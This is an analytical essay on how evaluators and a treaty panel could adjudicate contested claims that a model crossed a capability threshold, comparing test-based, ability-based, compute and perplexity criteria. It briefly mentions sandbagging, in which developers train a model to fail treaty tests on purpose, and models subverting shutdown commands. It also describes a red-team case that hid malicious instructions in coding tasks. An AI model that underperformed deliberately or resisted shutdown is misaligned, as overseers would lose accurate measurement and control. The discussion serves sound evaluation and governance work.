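# Adjudicating contested claims that an AI model crossed a capability threshold

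## What are evaluators disagreeing about?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule begins to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several AI companies have such thresholds in their safety policies, and European Union law relies on them too. Governments could also put them in a treaty, for instance by agreeing to restrict any model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Someone would then have to establish whether a particular model has that ability, and two competent laboratories can test what looks like the same model and reach opposite answers. An expert panel could settle the matter by examining the evidence and making a finding on which governments then act. No treaty in force contains a capability threshold, so no such panel has ever sat. But similar disputes have already arisen over the companies' own thresholds,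 and they are a reasonable guide to what a panel would face.

### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

Evaluators are people who test AI models, and they work for developers, government institutes or independent organisations. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they try to find out whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as coaching a novice through producing a pathogen.

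The methods differ considerably in cost and in the strength of their evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common ones. A developer can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, and stop testing if the new model scores consistently lower on, for example, biology questions. The developer can also test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in a route to harm, such as laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a long stretch of the attack by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model and comparing how often they succeed.

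A high score in any of these does not by itself make a model dangerous. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not remove the need to obtain centrifuges.

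The word "model" can also refer to different things under test. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. They may later train a finished model further, which is called fine-tuning and changes the weights again. Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. With a better scaffold, the same weights can solve problems they previously could not.

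A disputed score can understate or overstate a model's ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Doing too little of it, called under-elicitation, makes the result understate the model's ability. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment warned that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing might display it with different prompts, different fine-tuning or more tools. It also warned that a model can score well because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data, and would fail on new ones.

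### From a test result to a consequence

An if-then commitment usually links a test to a rule. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. The Carnegie primer described this logic when most such commitments were voluntary company policies, and noted that regulators could also enforce them. It also recommended a buffer. Most tests are easier than the real harmful task, so a good score suggests only that the capability may be near, and a cautious rule can take effect at that point.

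Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened real-world systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model named Astra. It therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

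OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the firmer evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

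OpenAI's threshold contains no score. The company ran tests, considered the results alongside expert work, and made a judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs descriptions of ability with safeguards, and the company states there that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels.

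Company policies have since influenced legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in part to these policies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as central to the AI Act and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices line up with that code and the Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). Under all these arrangements, a developer is bound by its own policy or accountable to a regulator. Under a treaty, a second state with its own laboratory and interests would also have the right to object.

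### An invented case

Suppose a treaty restricts any model that scores above 40% on a protected test of 100 tasks, which are kept secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. A laboratory in the developer's home state tests a new model and reports a score of 31%. Another party to the treaty challenges this result. Its own laboratory reports an average of 46% over five runs, using a better scaffold and ten times the computing budget.

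The treaty restricts the model at the second number but not at the first. It is possible that neither laboratory made a mistake. At least six different disagreements could explain the fifteen-point gap, and a panel would need to know which of them it was judging.

Evaluators can disagree about the wording of the threshold. A rule such as "exceeds 40%" is incomplete until someone specifies the scaffold, the budget, and whether the figure is an average or the best of several runs. If the drafters left these open, each laboratory may have applied a fair reading of the text. Drafters could also describe the forbidden ability directly and treat the test only as evidence of it, which would shift the dispute to whether the model has that ability.

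The laboratories may also have tested different things under the same name. The home state's laboratory might have tested an early checkpoint, and the challenger's a later one that had been fine-tuned. Even if the weights were identical, the set-up could differ. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra, for example, describe the model in the set-up that a selected group of security professionals would use, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. Someone who tested the ordinary product could honestly report much weaker hacking ability.

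Effort is the most visible difference in the invented case. A better scaffold and a tenfold budget might explain the entire gap. The challenger will argue that a determined user would go to the same trouble, and the developer's state will reply that almost any model looks dangerous if the tester puts in enough effort. Existing policies offer patchy guidance on this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve with provisions on accountability and only seven with provisions on elicitation.

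Scores can also differ by chance. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is why the Frontier Model Forum lists repeated runs with varied prompts as a good practice. The challenger's average is six tasks above the line, and the other laboratory's score is nine below it. Whether six tasks is a safe margin depends on how much the score varies between runs and how well the 100 tasks represent the wider ability that worries governments.

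Suppose next that a third laboratory uses the challenger's scaffold and the same budget but still cannot get 46%. The challenger may have made an error, or it may have left an important detail out of its write-up. Secrecy makes it harder to tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even when a developer has good reasons to withhold figures, outsiders cannot repeat an analysis that depends on them.

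Finally, the two sides may rely on different types of evidence. The developer's state might accept the 46% but present an experiment in which people with the model did no better at the real task than people without it. Evidence in biology already conflicts in this way. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different abilities. But they would support different rulings if the treaty referred only to "assistance with biological weapons".

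### Disputes about facts and disputes about meaning

These six disagreements do not all need the same kind of answer. One way to sort them is to ask whether the two laboratories would still disagree if both accepted every number and log file in the record. If they would not, the disagreement is about facts. For example, the score of a given checkpoint with a given scaffold and budget is a factual matter that more testing can settle, at least in principle. Whether the treaty's 40% refers to a score at that budget depends on what the rule means, so more runs would not help.

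In Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the two are hard to separate. The company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a doubled year would bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement.

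In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR examined an unredacted version of the report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

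A day after METR published its public report, METR staff member Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra compared the report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", but had not worked on the review or seen the unredacted material. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

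Evaluators disagree partly about how fast progress was and how much of the speed came from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power. These are factual questions, but they are hard to settle. Even with access to the private data, METR found that much of the evidence allowed several plausible readings. Evaluators also disagree about what the threshold means. Few would care much about the difference between 1.97 and 2, but a reader who gives weight to the word "expect" can declare the threshold met, while a reader who looks for an observed doubling cannot. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the claims concern different dates and subjects. METR's cautious majority had July in mind, while Cotra was writing in November. One of Anthropic's two November statements concerned a single model and the other concerned the company's future research, so both can be true, as Zinner points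 out.

A panel that received this file should first settle which model and date are in question, then agree on what the threshold's wording requires, and only then argue about the size of the acceleration. It would learn very little from a vote on "crossed or not crossed".

### The panel's finding and the governments' decision

A technical finding is separate from a decision about compliance. In the invented case, a panel could find that a particular checkpoint, with a particular scaffold and budget, scores above 40%. Deciding whether the developer's state has broken the treaty also involves questions on which testing specialists have no special authority: what the parties intended, whether the state acted in good faith, whether it deserves time to correct the problem, and what the other parties should do if it refuses.

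The same finding can have very different consequences. Schuett and colleagues distinguish a capability threshold, which a developer may pass if it has adequate safeguards, from a red line, which marks a capability as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Astra crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold and was on the market within days, because the company's framework allows release with adequate safeguards. Under a treaty with a red line at the same level, the same evidence would have kept the model off the market. The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mostly agreed that companies should disclose when they exceed a threshold, but did not agree on what else companies should do.

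How much risk a model poses is a further judgement, separate from whether it crossed a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also called it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. A panel asked to rule only on the threshold would have given governments a true answer without telling them how high the risk was, which is what many of them most wanted to know.

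Governments also have to choose which finding to act on. OpenAI tightened its security controls on Astra when it could not rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it was ready to say the capability was present. A treaty could attach consequences to either conclusion. Acting on "cannot rule out" will restrict some harmless models, while requiring proof will leave some dangerous ones unrestricted for a while. Governments should decide how to weigh these errors before a case arises, because otherwise the panel would be making a political choice and presenting it as a measurement.

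The separation will not be complete in practice. If the treaty does not specify a computing budget, the panel must choose one to determine whether the model exceeds 40%, and in the invented case that choice may decide the outcome. The panel can at least show how the result depends on the budget. If the evidence supports it, the panel could report that the model stays below 40% at the home laboratory's budget and exceeds it at ten times that amount, then let the parties say which budget they meant.

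## Should a treaty define the threshold by a test or by an underlying ability?

Much of the argument over the invented treaty arose because its drafters wrote "above 40%" without fully specifying the test and how to run it. They could repair the clause in two ways. They could add those details, which would make it a test-based threshold. Or they could use an ability-based threshold, dropping the number and restricting any model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The test score would then be one piece of evidence about that ability.

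If a treaty defines the threshold by a test, the panel checks whether a laboratory followed the protocol and reads off the result. Defining it by an underlying ability requires the panel to judge what a model can do from evidence that will never be complete.

### The case for a test

A government that accepts a test-based threshold knows what it has agreed to. Its developers can run the test while a model is still in training, see the score approach 40%, and change their plans. If another state objects, a third laboratory can repeat the run, and the panel has little room to favour anyone, which matters a great deal between states that distrust each other. A panel with wide discretion will eventually rule against a powerful party, which will accuse the experts of bias. That accusation is harder to make against a protocol the party itself approved years earlier. The dispute over Anthropic's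 threshold for automated research illustrates the problem of having no protocol, since the company's policy did not fix a method for measuring a doubling in progress.

But a test becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was once a standard test for language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, when random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that has not memorized the answer key cannot score much above 93%. A treaty limit of 95% on MMLU would therefore never have applied to any model, however capable. A limit of 85% would have covered GPT-4 and all its stronger successors without distinguishing between them.

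Even before a test reaches its ceiling, equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. A model might go from 35% to 45% on the invented treaty's 100 tasks because it learned one trick that solves ten similar tasks, or because it became better at hacking in general. The test-based rule counts both gains equally.

Tasks can also leak into training data, as OpenAI worried might have happened when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Secrecy helps, but a treaty test is hard to keep secret because several rival states need to run it, and more people see the tasks each time a laboratory runs the test.

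Companies that sell models usually want high benchmark scores, but a treaty limit also gives developers a reason to seek low ones. A developer could meet a limit defined by a test by training its model to fail tasks like those in the test, while leaving its other hacking skills intact and the model as dangerous as before.

### The case for an ability

Governments would restrict a hacking model because of what it could do to hospitals or power grids. An ability-based threshold refers to that danger directly, so it still applies when a particular test becomes useless. Evaluators can use new tests, expert trials or evidence from real incidents, and a developer gains nothing by learning which tasks one laboratory used.

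OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the advantage of defining a threshold by an underlying ability. If the company's threshold had been a score on ExploitBench, Astra would have crossed it even if the model had only memorised old flaws. Because the threshold described an ability, OpenAI could look for better evidence. A more worrying case would be a model that failed the official test and then broke into a real network in front of witnesses. A purely test-based treaty would leave that model unrestricted until the parties changed the test.

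The drawback is that people can dispute every application of the words. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is an example. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

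A panel would struggle to apply nearly every phrase of the first definition, which does not specify which humans set the standard, how many tasks make a broad range, or how much work still counts as an easy modification. The word "match" also covers systems that are only as good as people, which is surprising in a definition of superintelligence. Some current models already qualify on a loose reading, while a strict reading could exclude a model that outperforms most scientists but cannot do one ordinary task. The second definition sets a much higher bar but provides no way to tell how close a model is to it.

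The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, to catch danger earlier. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Supporters could reply that today's systems are indeed too dangerous. But they would then be defending a ban on existing products, which is a different policy from a ban on superintelligence, and legislators ought to know which one they are voting for. The summary's examples of dangerous capabilities include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Some models may do these things occasionally in a contrived test, but the summary does not specify how often or under what conditions a model must do them before the capability counts.

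Published red lines raise the same problem. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several, including that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and that no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. Evaluators could design a test for the first if someone put a figure on "serious". The second requires a judgment that experiments can't supply about how much power an AI system ought to have.

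Defenders of such lists can answer that diplomats agree on principles first and details later. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons set a precedent by leaving the specifics of inspection to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a fair reply to the complaint that a red line is too short, but it is less persuasive when the missing detail is the meaning of the prohibited act. Nuclear inspectors can account for material by weight, but nobody has a comparable unit for undue influence.

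### A treaty that defines an ability and limits computing

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Its companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No laboratory could test for this ability conclusively, because a model would have to destroy humanity to pass, and the treaty is meant to prevent that.

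The draft's working limits therefore apply to computing. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before they start, and smaller runs need no approval. Under a clause in the definitions, if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to create superintelligence.

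Under this treaty, a panel would usually count operations rather than decide whether a model could destroy humanity. The clause has no provision for a developer to prove afterwards that its model is harmless, although the agency's Executive Council can authorise exceptions in advance by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology. The draft requires parties to use either the raw total of operations or the equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the figure through its choice of format.

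A model's abilities matter again at the lower tier. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause, but the draft does not define "worrisome". A state that keeps its run under the limit and follows every procedure could still end up in a dispute over what its model can do. Such disputes would make up most of a panel's work.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a proxy for its ability. It tends to rise with what the model can do, but it does not measure any particular skill. It has practical advantages over a capability test, because developers can estimate it before the model exists and inspectors can look for the chips. A closely related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that verification is practical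 because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

They also concede that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. Several existing models exceed it. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, or four and five times the limit.

The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability also falls over time as software improves, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models each year. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that this effect is already large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. California's SB-53 defines a frontier model as one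 whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, many of the year's strongest models fall outside a law that legislators wrote for such models.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity as a proxy that might follow ability more closely than computing does. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Developers produce a base model by training a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to make a useful product.

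The calculation is simple. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is that average turned back into an ordinary number:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

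Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to watch. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

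OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

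A treaty that defined the threshold by a single measure of underlying ability, such as perplexity, would not need to list every dangerous skill in advance. Developers could also take the measurement before the later training that makes a model more capable in practice. The main weakness is that the measurement would then miss the gains from that training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable over that period, and almost all of the improvement came after pretraining.

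Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Second, developers can change the measured loss by altering the training set-up or the evaluation format. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

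Kaplan supports the first point by comparing models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models in the comparison differ more.

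| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty that prohibited any model with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable on this index. Epoch AI found that leading models improved by 16.6 points a year, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are more than a year's progress if Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale.

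This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the two positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is a first attempt to estimate how much a loss limit would achieve by itself. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's capability index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, later models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best public models as a group gained 13.3. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

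On these figures, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worth having. But Ivanov is unsure that the result holds for the leading companies' private models, and a real limit would give developers a reason to put much more effort into everything it did not cover.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each company measures it on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Models also divide text into pieces of different lengths, which affects the loss per piece. Suppose one model reads pieces of four characters on average and has a loss of 1.0 per piece, while another reads pieces of five characters and has a loss of 1.2. The second looks worse, but it predicts better per character, with a loss of 0.24 against 0.25. Ivanov corrected for this and used only text written after the models' training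 data ended. A treaty body would need to do the same with a shared, secret collection of text.

Cheating would still be possible. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Inspectors would notice something that crude, but there may be subtler ways to make a base model look worse than it is.

thezvi complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations but did not name a concrete alternative. Kaplan replied with three measures, which Faisal lists as a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers that governments care about. However, Anthropic and METR had just found the third hard to estimate. Using it instead of loss would make the limit more relevant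 but would also bring that dispute into the treaty.

### An ability as the rule, a test as the presumption

A treaty can define the threshold by ability and still use a number to assign the burden of proof. A model that exceeds the number counts as having the ability unless its developer shows otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. The draft treaty's assumption about unauthorised training is similar but harsher, since the developer has no stated opportunity to rebut it.

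Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places a general-purpose model in a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This rule is based on ability, and evaluators are to apply it with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The article also adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

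If a model's training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption applies without a capability test. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to produce the evidence. The presumption does not apply to a model that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if better algorithms make it perform as well as the leading models. The European Commission can still designate that model on the basis of its capabilities or impact, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

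There are two reasons not to copy the article directly into a treaty. First, "the most advanced models" is a standard that moves as models improve, while the 10²⁵ figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As more developers train above that figure, the presumption will cover models that are well behind the leaders, and the Commission will face more requests for exceptions. Second, although the presumption concerns capabilities, the Act lets a provider respond that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. That is sensible when the consequence is a set of additional duties. Under a treaty with a red line, however, a state could use the same provision to argue that its model has the forbidden ability but is safe in its hands, and a red line is meant to rule out that argument.

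A treaty could avoid the second problem by limiting the rebuttal to whether the model has the ability. In the invented case, the rule would restrict models that can break into well-defended systems without human help. A score above 40%, in a run that follows the agreed protocol, would create the presumption. The developer's state could respond, for example, that the tasks had leaked and offer results from a new set, but it could not rebut the presumption by promising to guard the weights.

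This would also clarify the dispute between the two laboratories. If the protocol specifies the home laboratory's smaller budget, the challenger's 46% does not create a presumption, but the panel still has to consider it as ordinary evidence about the ability. Under a purely test-based threshold, the panel would have rejected the result, and under a purely ability-based one, the parties would have had no agreed starting point.

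Once the presumption applies, the burden of proof should fall on the developer's state, because that side holds the weights, the training records and most of the expertise. A score below 40% should have a weaker effect. If it guaranteed that a model was lawful, developers would again have a reason to train for a low score. It could instead leave the challenger to prove the ability by other means. The drawback is that developers would have less certainty than under a pure test, though they would still know in advance which result shifts the burden. A fixed protocol also makes it easier to estimate the measurement error in a score.

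The hybrid fails if the ability is as vague as "undue influence", because neither side would know what evidence could rebut the presumption. It also fails if the proxy has little connection with the ability. Training computation might be a reasonable basis for presuming general capability, but it is a poor one for presuming skill with pathogens, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different biology data. For a specific danger, a test of the relevant skill is a better trigger.

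### Who may change the test

Someone must be able to replace a test that has leaked or reached its ceiling, and whoever holds that power can move the threshold without amending the treaty. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the agency's Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the 15-member Executive Council approves it. The Council first seeks consensus. If it has none after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

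This is fast, which suits a field where methods change within months, but it gives six governments a great deal of power over everyone else's industry. The European procedure is slower. The Commission may amend the 10²⁵ figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Two rival powers might accept a compromise in which they could tighten a limit quickly but temporarily, while loosening one would take a slower process and a larger majority.

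The worst arrangement is to let the party bound by a threshold revise it. Company policies allow this, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why outsiders object. In the 2025 version of its policy, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the 2026 wording, a model would have to replace the whole research staff or dramatically speed up progress. A model could therefore meet the 2025 threshold and still fall well short of the 2026 one.

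Such changes invite the criticism that companies weaken thresholds as soon as the thresholds start to constrain them. Companies can reasonably reply that they wrote the early versions before anyone knew how AI would be used in research, and that a badly placed threshold should be corrected. Outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right. A treaty can reduce the suspicion by letting a body that does not develop models decide on changes, and by requiring it to publish its reasons. The treaty should also bar changes to the test for a case already under way. Otherwise, a state that expects to lose could campaign for a new test instead of answering the evidence.

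When the body replaces a test, it needs to find the score on the new test that is equivalent to the old threshold. It could run both tests on the same set of older models. If models that scored about 40% on the old test score about 55% on the new one, then a threshold of 40% should become about 55%. A government that wants a different threshold can propose that openly, as a change of policy.

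## Which version of the model does a finding concern?

A capability threshold applies to "a model", but a product name is a poor guide to which model that is. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable is the general product and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted customers get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement for the next pair in November.

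On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that a model works through on a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A treaty with a limit of 58% would restrict Mythos but permit Fable, although both have the same weights. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards, which intervened on some tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the benchmark contains no hacking tasks, so the safeguards were reacting to harmless tasks. On two other benchmarks, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Those zeros show that the safeguards blocked the tasks, but not whether the weights could have done them.

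### One name, many objects

Most models go through refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version without this training for testing, and the two versions can score very differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model runs a simulated social media campaign for several weeks to depress turnout for a candidate. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused to take part. A panel that saw only the refusal might conclude that the model couldn't run such a campaign. Even a helpful-only version can understate ability, since Anthropic found that it still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks.

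Developers also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. The compressed copy needs less memory and usually loses a little accuracy. If the original is just above a threshold, that loss could put the copy below it.

Some products route requests between models. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, attacked Fable 5.1 by hiding malicious instructions in coding tasks, but safeguards diverted 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attack success rate published for Fable 5.1, 9.26%, therefore mostly describes Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these were only the requests that the safeguards did not divert, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two models.

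This is easy to miss in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the previous version's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. In Gray Swan's coding test, they intervened on 99% of requests. Tests for dangerous abilities consist largely of the requests most likely to be diverted.

A tester can also get the settings wrong without noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed. The test itself may change. On the old version of a virology exam, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the exam, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but if a treaty set a limit of 0.57, the update would change which model exceeded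 it.

### Mix-ups between versions

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, to test an unreleased model, o3-preview. It scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% on the same puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it returned only 37 of 100 answers, too few for ARC Prize to publish a ranking.

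OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. The public model could also process images, had less compute for each answer, and had been fine-tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the public model on it directly. Because several things changed at once, the scores can't be used to tell which change mattered most. If a treaty had set a limit of 60%, two sides could have disagreed about whether o3 crossed it, one citing the preview's score and the other the public model's, even though both scores were reported correctly.

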